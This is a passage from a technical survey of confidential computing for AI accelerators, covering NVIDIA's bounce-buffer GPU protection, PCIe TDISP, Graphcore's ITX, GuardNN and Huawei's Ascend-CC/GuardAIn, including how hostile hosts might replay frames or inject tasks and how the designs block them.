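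1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights with AES-GCM and puts the encrypted copy in a bounce buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted copy by DMA.
3. The copy engine checks the authentication tag and decrypts the weights into the protected region.

Results return the same way in reverse. Message counters guard against replay, as they do for Graviton's commands. Software does the encryption on the CPU side.

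Bounce buffers also let NVIDIA keep Unified Virtual Memory, which automatically moves pages to whichever processor needs them. The driver encrypts each page as it leaves protected memory, without any action by the application.

#### Blocking the host's access to registers

The host must also lose control of the GPU's registers, since an attacker could use them to change settings or inspect the GPU's state. NVIDIA's barrier for the main set of registers, called the BAR0 Decoupler, leaves a few available so that the data center can still manage the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a server's remote management controller can see only general health information in this mode, and that the GPU disables its debugging port and performance counters.

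Gu and colleagues tested the barrier by reading all 16 MB of this register space, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing off, about 8% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value and 80% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published a full description of these registers, so the researchers could not tell what the 1,042 locations do or whether they are dangerous.

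#### Why this arrangement needs a trusted CPU

NVIDIA's driver negotiates the master secret and gives CUDA its keys. It also manages GPU memory, sends commands to the GPU's management firmware and orders the erasure of freed memory. If the driver ran in the untrusted operating system, the host would hold the keys to every protected channel.

The driver is one end of the encrypted connection, so encrypting more of the traffic would not solve this. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. To remove the driver from the TCB, NVIDIA would have to give the keys to another trusted party and make the GPU check the driver's allocations, as Graviton does.

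NVIDIA's GPUs work in confidential mode only with a CPU TEE. A user could in principle run the driver on a trusted machine elsewhere, but NVIDIA does not offer this.

### What the independent study could verify

Gu and colleagues' work is valuable because much of NVIDIA's system is closed. They modified the open-source parts of the driver to record its activity, and they read the shared buffers from the hypervisor, as an attacker could. They also replaced the encryption library that CUDA uses with a version that logged each call. They had to compare these observations with NVIDIA's talks and patents to explain what happens inside the GPU.

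Their tests used one H100 at a time on a server with AMD processors. They identified six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What the researchers observed | Weakness or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted commands and replies, with readable headers | The host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing queue positions |
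| Memory transfers through the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents in both directions | Timing reveals something about size |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted reports | A visible pointer shows when a fault occurs |
| Unified Virtual Memory | Signed commands for set-up, then encrypted commands | The queue used for set-up is exposed, but signatures should stop forged commands |
| Memory erasure | Signed but readable commands | The host could alter the signal that erasure is complete |
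| CUDA copies and kernel launches | The keys that CUDA fetches and its calls to the encryption library | The handling of launch commands is unknown |

The contents of the transfers that the researchers could inspect were encrypted or signed. Possible changes to command order are more serious than the metadata leaks because they affect integrity, although Gu and colleagues describe the damage as partial.

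Some weaknesses come from adapting an older driver that NVIDIA built for a trusted host, so its engineers have to find and protect each route separately. Others come from the hardware. SEC2 can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it cannot hide or protect the signal it sends when it finishes erasing memory.

The CUDA route matters most because it carries users' data, models and kernels, but it is the least understood. Gu and colleagues infer that CUDA encrypts the data and kernel code for a copy engine, and that SEC2 or a similar unit fetches and decrypts the launch instructions. That would be a sensible design, but they could not confirm it. They also could not establish which processor on the GPU turns on confidential mode, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents identify different ones.

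The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. The results apply to the two driver versions they tested, 550 and 570, and later versions may have fixed some of the problems.

### TDISP: letting the device into private memory

Bounce buffers require an extra copy and software encryption on the CPU. They also make mistakes more likely, because developers have to decide which data needs protection. The PCIe standard now includes the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which avoids bounce buffers by letting a confidential virtual machine accept a device as trusted and give it direct access to private memory.

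TDISP relies on a trusted component at each end. On the host, a TEE security manager sets the rules and keeps the hypervisor from interfering. On the device, a device security manager enforces them. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The two managers set up an SPDM session, and the host's manager checks the device's identity and firmware measurements.
2. They install keys for Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and detects tampering.
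3. The device locks its configuration, so that the host cannot change it after the checks.
4. The virtual machine examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
5. The device starts running in trusted mode. It marks its trusted traffic with a special bit, and the host's IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory each device can reach, lets it access the virtual machine's private memory.

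TDISP's configuration lock serves much the same purpose as HIX's lockdown. With TDISP, the device also proves its identity with a certificate, and IDE protects the bus against physical probes.

Linux kernel developers explain that AMD's version of the host's security manager, SEV-TIO, uses firmware on a separate coprocessor. Intel's TDX Connect and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture use software in a protected mode of the main CPU. On all three, Linux lets the security manager handle the encryption keys. A virtual machine can then request attestation of the device from the manager, which it could not do if the untrusted host had installed the keys.

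TDISP makes security depend more on the CPU, because the security manager and the IOMMU must both work correctly. The driver also stays in the virtual machine's TCB. A GPU accepted through TDISP can reach the virtual machine's private memory, whereas bounce buffers limit even a malicious GPU to shared pages. Users therefore have to trust the GPU's firmware more with TDISP.

### What is available in late 2026

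Confidential GPUs are now ordinary commercial products, and the documented way to use them still relies on bounce buffers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container platform list the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, with recent AMD or Intel server processors. The H100, H200 and B200 can also be assigned in groups to one virtual machine, although the links between GPUs are unencrypted on Hopper.

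TDISP has taken longer than its developers expected. AnandP, an Intel employee, announced in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* that the processors were ready and predicted that operating systems and devices would follow later in 2025. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described TDISP as an option for Blackwell, given a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the paper they described it as a future feature. Gu and colleagues later found from the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell supported only encrypted transfers through staging buffers.

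Linux support was one of the missing pieces. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication. That month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed code for AMD processors that would let a virtual machine lock and accept a device, leaving direct access to private memory for a later phase. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed Intel TDX Connect support for link encryption, which is only a prerequisite for assigning a trusted device. In April, Arm's code for virtual machines was at the request-for-comments stage, in *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM*.

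Cloud providers can use modified versions of Linux, so some may have TDISP working before the standard version supports it. But public sources do not show that any provider offers NVIDIA GPUs over TDISP in production.

The question remains open for NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin. Intel (2026) lists an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer" as the protection for data moving between CPU and GPU in the DGX Rubin NVL8, which uses Intel Xeon 6 host processors.

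The larger Vera Rubin NVL72 has a different design, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* describes a TEE that covers the whole rack and encrypts data on its high-speed connections. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises almost the same speed as without encryption and no changes to customers' code. It credits the speed partly to NVLink-C2C, its direct connection between CPU and GPU.

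NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU in the NVL72, so a customer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD for the host processor, but the CPU is still part of the TCB.

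## Graphcore's ITX: running a precompiled job with an untrusted host

Graphcore's IPU can work without a trusted driver because the compiler plans the whole job in advance, and the host only has to deliver the compiled program and its data. Researchers at Microsoft and Graphcore used this in ITX (IPU Trusted Extensions), which protects a job without trusting the host's CPU or software.

### The case for trusting only the accelerator

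On the server, ITX requires the user to trust only the IPU, a security chip on the same board, and the firmware and wiring that connect them. The user must also trust the machine-learning framework and the compiler, but these run on the user's own premises, where the cloud provider has no access to them.

ITX also works with any host CPU. A cloud provider can attach IPUs to a server whose processor has no TEE, or replace an Intel processor with an AMD one, without changing what users have to trust. A flaw in SGX or SEV-SNP doesn't affect an ITX job that uses neither.

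Finally, an ITX job has the whole IPU to itself until it ends. An attacker therefore can't run a program next to the victim's and learn secrets from how the two compete for caches and other resources, as they could on a shared processor. This means customers cannot share a chip, but Vaswani and colleagues argue that most AI jobs need at least one accelerator anyway, and the largest need thousands. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs also serve one virtual machine at a time, so ITX's advantage over them is smaller. But in NVIDIA's design, sensitive work also runs on the host CPU, which other customers may be using.

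### Why the IPU suits this approach

The prototype's IPU, the GC200, has 1,472 tiles. Each tile is a core with its own small memory, and together the tiles hold about 900 MB, all of it on the chip. In each round of work, all the tiles wait for each other at a barrier, exchange data, and then compute until the next barrier.

The compiler splits each layer of a neural network among the tiles, assigns memory and threads, and generates separate code for each tile, including the instructions for fetching input and writing results. The host runtime copies input data into a ring buffer in main memory, and the tiles read it when their programs reach the fetch instructions.

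This arrangement prevents many of the attacks that a hostile host can carry out by altering a GPU's commands. The compiled IPU program specifies where each copy goes and which code runs, and the host has no commands to change either once the program is running. The program also fixes which memory it writes out, so the host can't use Dhar and colleagues' attack of exporting the decrypted input as if it were the result.

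The host can still put the wrong data in the ring buffer or present data in the wrong order, but the IPU can detect both using encryption and frame numbers.

Because the memory is on the chip, traffic between it and the cores never leaves the package, so ITX doesn't have to encrypt it. On-chip memory also responds in a fixed time, so the cores need neither caches nor speculative execution, both of which have caused side channels in CPUs. The compiler can check that a program's pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on the data, and add padding where it does.

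The fixed schedule should also make timing attacks harder. Vaswani and colleagues reason that the host can measure how long the IPU takes to process a whole batch, but not each layer. Hunt and colleagues' attack on GPUs needed the times of individual kernels. The host can still see the number and size of the batches. Vaswani and colleagues argue from the design, and left attempts to break the hardware for future work.

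### Trusted mode

The board's security chip, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), contains the root of trust and manages each TEE. To create a TEE, the CCU waits until no transfers are in progress between the host and the IPU. It then switches the IPU into trusted mode, wipes every tile's memory and measures the configuration registers.

On an ordinary IPU, the host can read and write tile memory over MMIO. In trusted mode, only the CCU and the board's control microcontroller can reach the tile memory and configuration registers. The tiles can still fetch the job's input from the host's ring buffer.

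The only way out of trusted mode is to reset the chip. An ordinary reset leaves tile memory intact, so a hostile host could interrupt a job and read what remained. ITX therefore extends the reset to erase the tile memory and encryption keys. After a reset of the whole board, the control microcontroller wipes the tile memory before it reconnects the host.

The IPU also reports security errors directly to the CCU through a dedicated pin, so the host cannot suppress them. If data fails authentication, for example, the CCU can end the job.

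### Encrypted transfers and numbered frames

Unlike Graviton's prototype, the IPU has four AES-GCM engines between its PCIe interface and its tiles. Data enters through two of them and leaves through the other two. Each engine can process 16 GB per second, so the four can keep up with the PCIe connection.

Each engine can hold 16 keys, so one job can use data from several parties without the parties sharing a key. The engine selects the key based on which tile requested the data. The IPU stores this choice while it waits for the host's reply, so the host cannot influence which key the engine uses.

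#### The size of a frame

ITX divides code and data into frames of up to 1,024 bytes, the largest read that the IPU supports over PCIe. A frame starts with a 16-byte initialization vector (IV), which serves as its unique number, and ends with a 16-byte authentication tag. A full frame therefore carries

1,024 − 16 − 16 = 992 bytes of data.

The IV and tag take up 32 of each frame's 1,024 bytes, or about 3.1%. A 32-by-32-pixel color picture, at one byte per color value, contains 3,072 bytes. If it starts in a new frame, it needs four frames, because three can carry only 2,976 bytes.

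#### Detecting replayed and reordered data

An authentication tag shows that a frame is genuine, but not that it is the frame the tile requested. A hostile host could save a frame and supply it again later, and the tag would still be valid. The host could change the trained model this way without decrypting anything.

ITX prevents this by giving every frame a number that identifies its place. For data, the number combines a marker for the type of stream, the stream's identifier and the frame's position in the stream. For program code, it combines a marker for code, the IPU and tile numbers, and the frame's position. The code on each tile computes the expected number and compares it with the one that arrives.

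Suppose a tile requests frame 7 of a stream of training labels, and the host wants it to use frame 6 again.

- If the host sends frame 6 unchanged, the engine accepts the tag, but the tile finds a 6 where it expected a 7 and raises a security exception.
- If the host changes the number on frame 6 to 7, the engine rejects the frame, because AES-GCM uses the IV to compute the tag.
- If the host sends frame 7 of a different stream, the key or the stream's identifier will be wrong.

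Graviton's counters require messages to arrive in order, whereas an ITX frame carries its own number, so many tiles can fetch data in parallel.

AES-GCM needs a different IV for every frame encrypted under the same key, so the compiler never repeats a number within a stream. The numbers don't depend on the batch size or on which tile reads the data, so a data owner can encrypt a dataset once and use it to train several models, as Vaswani and colleagues note.

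### A training job in offline mode

In offline mode, the one the researchers built, the parties prepare everything in advance and don't have to stay connected while the job runs. Suppose a company wants to train its model on scans from two hospitals, and none of the three wants to reveal its secrets to the others or the cloud provider.

1. The company compiles the training job in a clean room of its own. The compiler produces the IPU program and a job manifest, which lists the hash of the program, the points at which the IPU has to synchronize with the host, and the keys it needs at each point. The company encrypts the program and the model's initial weights.
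2. Each hospital prepares and encrypts its scans and labels in its own clean room. All three parties also create public key shares for a Diffie-Hellman exchange and sign them. They upload these with the encrypted files.
3. Anyone can now start the job. The untrusted runtime on the server asks the CCU to create a TEE and passes it the manifest and key shares. The CCU puts the IPU in trusted mode, checks the signatures on the key shares and generates its own share.
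4. The CCU issues an attestation report. This covers the IPU's configuration, the small program that will load the job (the bootloader), the manifest, the identity of each party, who supplies each input and who will receive the trained model.
5. The company and the hospitals check the report. Each party that is satisfied encrypts its data keys for the CCU, along with a random value that it generates for this run.
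6. The CCU decrypts the keys. It combines the random values into new keys for the checkpoints and the trained model. The parties can then disconnect.
7. The CCU installs the bootloader on every tile. The bootloader fetches the encrypted program from main memory, frame by frame, and checks the frame numbers.
8. The CCU loads the keys for the data, and training begins. The engines decrypt each batch as it arrives. At the end they encrypt the trained model before it leaves the chip.

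Vaswani and colleagues work through a similar job with one model provider and two data providers. It uses five keys and has seven synchronization points:

| Point | Contents of the ring buffer | Keys that the CCU loads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | Keys for checkpoints and the trained model |
| 1 | Encrypted program | Model provider's key |
| 2 | First batch of images and labels | Both data providers' keys |
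| 3 | Second batch | No change |
| 4 | Encrypted checkpoint from the tiles | No change |
| 5 | Final batch | No change |
| 6 | Encrypted trained model from the tiles | No change |

The runtime fills the buffer and signals the CCU to load the keys at the right points. If the runtime departs from the manifest, the tiles receive data they cannot decrypt, and the job stops. A malicious runtime can therefore stop the job but cannot use the key schedule to read or alter it.

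The key to the trained model depends on random values from all three parties. The parties can exchange these values to reconstruct the key, or the CCU can send it to the recipients named in the attestation report. The hospitals therefore know who will receive the model before they release their data. The model itself could still reveal something about the scans it was trained on. Encryption doesn't prevent that, so Vaswani and colleagues point to changes in the training algorithm, such as differential privacy.

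Offline mode suits training because the data exists before the job starts. ITX could also answer requests from a small, stable group of users by assigning each user a key. For a large and changing group, the ITX paper proposes a trusted server, possibly running in a CPU enclave, that collects and re-encrypts requests.

#### Checkpoints

Long training jobs save checkpoints so that they can continue after a failure. In ITX, a checkpoint's frame numbers include how many times the job has resumed and how many checkpoints it has saved since the last resumption, so the tiles can detect whether the host has altered a checkpoint or swapped it for another. Each resumption uses a new key for later checkpoints. The CCU can open the old checkpoint only after all the parties supply their earlier random values again.

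ITX doesn't guarantee that a job resumes from its latest checkpoint. The parties can see in the attestation report which checkpoint the host chose, but the CCU has no trusted storage to record which is newest. A hostile host could therefore resume from an older checkpoint and waste the work done since.

### Trusting the compiler

Static compilation moves much of the responsibility from the driver to the compiler. If the compiler translates the model wrongly, the IPU will run the wrong program, and neither encryption nor attestation will reveal the mistake.

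Confidentiality also depends on the compiler, which has to keep the frame numbers unique and generates the tile code that marks outgoing data for encryption. The engines let unmarked data through unchanged, so a malicious compiler could produce a program that sends secrets to the host unencrypted.

In the ITX proposal, every party reviews the job and compiles it locally, and matching outputs rule out tampering by any single party. The manifest contains a hash of the program, and the attestation report contains a measurement of the manifest, so each party can check that the IPU will run the program that party compiled.

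This is a good defense against a dishonest partner, but it requires the compiler to produce identical output on different machines. The hospitals also have to see the training script, so the company can keep its weights secret from them but not the structure of its model. And if everyone uses the same faulty compiler, their results will match and the fault will go undetected.

Trust in the compiler is still easier to manage than trust in a driver on the server. The parties can choose the compiler version, run it on machines they control and compare the output before releasing any data. A driver runs on the cloud provider's machine and controls the accelerator during the job.

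### What the tests measured

The ITX circuits take up less than 1% of the chip and required no changes to its cores or memory. Vaswani and colleagues tested them on one of the two IPUs on a development board made in 2020. They ran the IPU at 900 MHz, although they say 1,400 MHz is possible.

They trained three versions of ResNet, each named for its number of layers, on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained the same networks without an accelerator, in a confidential virtual machine using SEV-SNP and 48 cores of an AMD server processor. Models trained on the IPU were equally accurate with and without ITX.

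| Network | Unprotected IPU, pictures per second | IPU with ITX, pictures per second | Added training time | SEV-SNP server, pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% (about 34 seconds) | 1,276 |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% (about 26 seconds) | 446 |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% (34 seconds) | 212 |

ITX added a similar amount of time in all three tests, though the percentages differ widely. ResNet-110 took 1,123 seconds with ITX and 1,089 without. ResNet-20 took only about a minute without ITX, so a similar delay was a much larger percentage of its running time.

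Most of the delay came from work that ITX does once per job. Vaswani and colleagues attribute 40% of the delay to setting up the TEE and attestation, 43% to launching the job and loading keys, 13% to shutting down, and 4% to encryption during training. If the same percentages apply to ResNet-110, encryption added between one and two seconds to a job of about 18 minutes.

Vaswani and colleagues' headline figure of less than 5% therefore applies only to the largest of the three networks. But they reasonably expect the overhead to become negligible in longer jobs. If the fixed delay stayed at 34 seconds, it would add about 0.1% to a ten-hour job. Jobs that use many chips might take longer to set up, but the tests provide no evidence about such jobs.

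With ITX, the IPU was 13 to 17 times as fast as the SEV-SNP server. Most of this difference comes from comparing an AI chip with a CPU, since the IPU was 12 to 20 times as fast without protection on either side. An organization limited to CPU TEEs could therefore run its workloads much faster on a protected accelerator. The researchers did not test a confidential GPU, so the result doesn't show whether ITX is faster than one.

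#### What the prototype left out

The prototype supports only one IPU. That was enough for ResNet, but a language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 14 GB for its weights alone. Holding them in tile memory would take about 16 of these chips. The hardware also doesn't encrypt the links between IPUs, so a job spread over several chips would be exposed to someone with physical access.

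The prototype's bootloader doesn't check the program's hash after decrypting it. This matters most to the data owners, because the company in the example has the key that encrypts the program. It could show the hospitals a harmless program and load a different one that leaks their scans. The full design would detect the substitution by comparing the program's hash with the manifest.

The researchers also hadn't implemented secure resumption from a checkpoint. The prototype's compiler put code, data, checkpoints and results in a single key region, although the hardware can separate them. The tests therefore measured encryption speed but didn't fully check the separation between parties that distrust each other.

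### Did ITX reach a product?

ITX does not appear to have become a product. Graphcore did sell the GC200, the chip that contains ITX's circuits, and its *Product description* for the commercial IPU-POD64 system lists 64 of them. But an ITX job also needs the CCU, its firmware, and a modified compiler and runtime. In 2022, Vaswani and colleagues called their board a "non-production development board" and wrote that significant work remained before production.

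Graphcore's later documents contain no clear sign of that work. The *Product description* for the Bow-2000, a newer machine, gives detailed specifications but lists no root of trust, attestation or trusted mode. *API changes* records that Graphcore removed "verified transfers", including a setting for key identifiers, from its TensorFlow software. The name suggests a connection with ITX, but the document doesn't establish one.

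The business relationship behind the project also weakened. In 2019, Microsoft became the first large public cloud vendor to offer IPUs, according to AIwire's *Microsoft Azure Adds Graphcore’s IPU* (2019). UKTN's *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* (2022) cited a report in The Times that the deal to supply Azure had collapsed. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes the company's use of NVIDIA hardware for confidential AI.

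Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million in 2022 and losses of $205 million, and SoftBank bought it in July 2024, according to Peddie in *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*. Because the company's difficulties went well beyond ITX, the lack of an ITX product is weak evidence against the design.

SoftBank has since put more money into Graphcore. In *Europe's AI chip moment*, Harold (2026) counts Graphcore among the established chip companies getting a second chance. Graphcore's next chip, Izanagi, is due to combine IPU technology with an Arm-based server CPU. The company has not announced that Izanagi will include ITX.

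## Running ordinary AI software with an untrusted host: GuardNN, Ascend-CC and GuardAIn

ITX needs a program that the compiler has fixed in advance, but AI developers often work more interactively. In the eager mode of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, a program on the host sends the accelerator one operation at a time and can use each result to choose the next. In graph mode, the framework sends a whole list of operations at once.

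Eager mode is difficult for an accelerator-only design because the program that chooses the next operation runs on the untrusted host. GuardNN lets the host choose any operation but ensures that none can reveal data. Ascend-CC and its revised version, GuardAIn, work with PyTorch but check the list of operations before running it.

### GuardNN: instructions that cannot reveal data

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, propose a neural-network chip that sets up an encrypted session directly with a remote user. The host relays the messages and decides which operation the chip runs next. The chip has three ordinary instructions, for computing layers and training them, and GuardNN adds seven more:

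| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| GetPK | Returns the chip's public key and certificate |
| InitSession | Agrees on a session key with the user, clears the chip's state and picks a new key for its external memory |
| SetWeight and SetInput | Decrypt the user's weights or input with the session key and encrypt them again for the chip's memory |
| SetReadFID | Tells the chip which intermediate result it is about to read, so that it can decrypt it |
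| ExportOutput | Encrypts the result with the session key |
| SignOutput | Signs hashes of the input, weights, output and instructions |

None of these instructions outputs secrets unencrypted, so the host can issue them in any order without learning the data. If the host opens a session of its own, InitSession first erases the previous user's data and keys. If the host gives SetReadFID the wrong value, the chip decrypts the data incorrectly and computes nonsense, but it still encrypts the result before output.

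A CPU enclave can't offer this guarantee, because the program inside it can output unencrypted data. An attacker who changed the program could make it reveal secrets, so an enclave has to protect the program's integrity even if the user cares only about confidentiality. GuardNN can omit integrity protection, which makes it simpler and faster.

The guarantee also requires that the chip's timing and memory accesses don't depend on the data. Hua and colleagues argue that this is true of neural-network accelerators that don't skip calculations based on the values they process. They treat the network's structure as public.

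The security instructions take little time. On an FPGA prototype, setting up a session took 23.1 milliseconds, and loading the weights took 2.2 to 43.3 milliseconds, depending on the network. Both happen once per session. Importing a picture took 0.1 milliseconds.

#### Can the host change the answer?

Vaswani and colleagues object in their ITX paper that GuardNN does not guarantee integrity, because an attacker who controls the CPU can tamper with the instruction schedule. For example, the host could skip a layer of a network that classifies medical scans. The scan would stay secret, but the user could receive the wrong diagnosis.

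This objection is correct for GuardNN's basic mode, but Hua and colleagues also describe an optional integrity mode. In this mode, the chip checks its external memory for tampering and hashes each instruction together with its arguments. At the end, SignOutput signs the hashes with the chip's private key. If the host skipped a layer, the instruction hash would differ from the one the user expects.

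The integrity mode detects tampering only after the computation has finished. It also requires the user to know the correct sequence of instructions. If the host chose the sequence during the computation, the user would need a copy of it and some way to judge whether it was correct.

The evidence for this mode is also weaker, because Hua and colleagues' FPGA prototype protected only confidentiality and they tested the memory integrity checks in simulation. They timed the signing step at 4.8 milliseconds.

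GuardNN's design gives each chip a private key, a certificate and an instruction for signing evidence about a job, yet the survey by Wang and colleagues lists no attestation module for it. The case for calling GuardNN a complete accelerator-only design is therefore stronger than the survey suggests.

#### One user owns everything

GuardNN uses one session key to protect the weights, the input and the output. This is enough if one user owns both the model and the data. If a hospital used another company's model, they would have to share the key, and either could then decrypt the other's secrets.

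Giving each party its own key would not be enough to keep the model confidential. A host working with the hospital could have the chip export the weights as if they were a result, and the chip would encrypt them with the hospital's key, so the hospital could read them. When the owners of the model and the data distrust each other, keeping the model confidential requires control over which operations run.

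### Ascend-CC and GuardAIn: one design in two papers

Dhar and colleagues designed Ascend-CC for this three-party case. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues presented a revised version, *GuardAIn*, at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Both papers use Huawei's Ascend 910A and report the same inference results, so GuardAIn does not independently confirm Ascend-CC. It adds stricter memory rules, support for training and a fuller account of the design's limits.

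GuardAIn requires no new hardware. Dhar and colleagues added about 2,000 lines of code to the chip's firmware and to the host's driver, runtime and PyTorch adapter. They could do this because the Ascend 910A already has the parts they needed:

- Thirty-two AI cores run the neural network.
- Four general-purpose AI CPU cores have instructions for fast encryption.
- A task scheduler, which combines hardware and firmware, gives work to both kinds of core.
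- A system memory management unit (SMMU) controls which parts of the chip's memory the host can reach over PCIe.
- A control CPU manages the SMMU and the PCIe connection.

By contrast, ITX needed new circuits. Dhar and colleagues call ITX's hardware changes extensive, although the circuits took up very little of the IPU. GuardAIn's more important advantage is that a manufacturer could add it to existing chips through a firmware update.

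#### A protected run

Suppose a company offers a secret language model and a customer wants to send it a confidential prompt.

1. The company and the customer each agree on a key with the chip using Diffie-Hellman. The chip also sends a signed measurement of its firmware.
2. The host copies the encrypted model and the encrypted prompt into the chip's memory. It also writes a queue of tasks, each of which tells the chip to run one operation.
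3. The host calls executeModel. Before running anything, the task scheduler orders the control CPU to remove the host's memory mappings from the SMMU. The host can then no longer read or change the model, the prompt, the working memory or the task queue.
4. Once the control CPU confirms that the mappings are gone, the scheduler checks the order of the tasks.
5. The AI CPU cores decrypt and check the program code, and then decrypt the model's weights and the prompt.
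6. The chip runs the model.
7. An AI CPU core encrypts the result with the customer's key.
8. The chip overwrites the prompt with zeros and restores the host's access to the memory that held the prompt and the result. The host copies out the encrypted result.

The host might interrupt the chip between steps 3 and 5 to try to make decryption start while the memory is still accessible. This only stops the job, because the scheduler won't start decryption without the control CPU's confirmation. Similarly, the scheduler restores access in step 8 only after the encryption task reports success.

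The model stays decrypted and inaccessible to the host between prompts. For each new prompt, the chip has to lock and unlock only the memory for the input and the result.

#### Removing mappings instead of checking every page

Graviton's GPU checks who owns each page whenever the driver changes a mapping. GuardAIn manages memory more simply. The host still chooses where to put everything, but the chip cuts off the host's access before any secrets appear in memory.

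The host could still abuse its choice of addresses. For example, it could declare that the result will be stored where the model already is. When the chip later unlocked the result, it would also unlock part of the model.

GuardAIn's memory manager therefore records every allocated region and whether it is for input, output or both. It rejects an output region that overlaps memory already in use. It keeps memory that held secrets locked until the chip has encrypted or erased the contents. Only the task scheduler can request mapping changes, so the host can't restore its own access during a run.

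This approach works for one model and one data owner at a time. Supporting several users would require tracking which user owns each page. The chip would also have to manage its own page tables, which the host's runtime currently manages as part of a memory space shared by the host and the chip.

### How task attestation catches an injected copy

Locking the memory stops the host from changing the task queue during the run, but the host wrote the queue in the first place. Dhar and colleagues use matrix multiplication to show why this matters. The program has three tasks:

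1. Copy matrices M1 and M2 to the chip.
2. Multiply them and store the result as M3.
3. Copy M3 back to the host.

A malicious host could insert a task that copies some of the model's weights into M3 before the last task runs. The chip would encrypt M3 with the data owner's key as usual, and the data owner would receive the weights along with the result. Encryption can't prevent this leak because the data owner has the key.

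Task attestation prevents it by checking that the chip is about to run the model owner's code in the intended order. The check uses MACs, which only a holder of the right key can compute. KM is the model owner's key, KD is the data owner's key, and B1, B2 and B3 are the code for the three tasks.

1. The model owner computes a MAC for each piece of code with KM, and then a single MAC over those three MACs in order. This last MAC, the sequence tag, identifies the whole program. The model owner gives it to the data owner.
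2. The host loads the code into the chip's memory, say at addresses 10, 20 and 30. It writes these addresses into the three tasks and sends the list to the data owner.
3. The data owner uses KD to compute two more MACs, P1 over the list of addresses and P2 over the sequence tag, and returns both to the host.
4. The host passes P1 and P2 to the chip and calls executeModel. The chip removes the host's access to the memory and the task queue.
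5. The task scheduler reads the addresses from the queue and computes their MAC with KD. If the answer differs from P1, the scheduler stops the job.
6. An AI CPU core decrypts the code at each address and checks its MAC. It recomputes the sequence tag with KM, and then P2 with KD. It decrypts the weights only if the result matches the P2 that the host supplied.

Suppose the host adds its copying task at address 40. The queue now contains the addresses 10, 20, 40 and 30, so its MAC doesn't match P1 and the scheduler stops the job.

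The host could instead send all four addresses to the data owner and get a valid P1 for them, because the data owner can't tell which addresses are right. But the check of P2 in step 6 would fail, because the chip would find four pieces of code and the sequence tag covers only three. Even a data owner working with the host couldn't make the check pass, because computing a sequence tag for the altered program requires KM.

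The published protocol may have a gap. A task contains the addresses of both its code and its operands, but the protocol describes a check only on the code addresses. A dishonest data owner and the host might leave the multiplication in place but point it at the model's weights instead of M1. If M2 were the identity matrix, the result would be a copy of the weights. The rule against overlapping outputs wouldn't stop this, because the result would go to the correct place. The firmware may also check the operands, but the papers don't describe this.

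Task attestation also can't show that the model owner's code is harmless. A malicious model could copy the prompt into its output, but this would achieve little, since only the data owner can decrypt the output. A bug that copied weights into the output would be more serious, but Dhar and colleagues leave such bugs out of scope.

### The trusted software on the chip

The driver that removes the host's mappings runs on the control CPU, under the chip's small Linux kernel. Users have to trust this kernel, because an attacker who took it over could restore the host's access after the chip had decrypted the model.

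The firmware signature check keeps the cloud provider from replacing the kernel. But the control CPU also receives all command messages from the host's runtime, so an attacker can send it malformed commands in search of a bug.

Outsiders can't easily look for such bugs because, as the conference's reviewers noted, the source code would not be public. A customer can use a measurement to check that the chip is running a particular version of the firmware, but has to rely on Huawei for assurance that this version is secure.

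The host can also see the model's structure, because its runtime uses the list of layers to create the tasks. The model owner can replace the layers' names with random text, but the layout remains visible. GuardAIn's security analysis excludes side channels, including timing attacks like the one by Hunt and colleagues.

### What the tests measured

Dhar and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, and several versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, GuardAIn slowed inference by 0.91% for GPT-Neo-125M and 0.028% for Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B. The Ascend-CC paper reports the same two figures.

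Overheads this low are plausible because decrypting a prompt takes far less time than processing it. If each token is eight bytes, a 2,000-token prompt is only 16 kilobytes. The chip can decrypt that in a small fraction of a millisecond, while a large model may need seconds to process it.

The two figures leave out several costs:

- **Short prompts.** GPT-Neo-125M was 16% slower with 50 tokens and 5.3% slower with 500. A short prompt takes less time to process, so the fixed cost of protection is a larger share. For the Llama models, the overhead was generally below 0.1% at every length tested.
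- **Loading the model.** GuardAIn added about 0.17 seconds to the loading time of GPT-Neo-125M, an increase of 50% to 71%. Dhar and colleagues found a similar trend for the Llama models, which take much longer to load. Llama-3-8B took 26 seconds.
- **Larger batches.** The inference tests processed one request at a time. Dhar and colleagues say that larger batches increase the overhead slightly, but give no figures.

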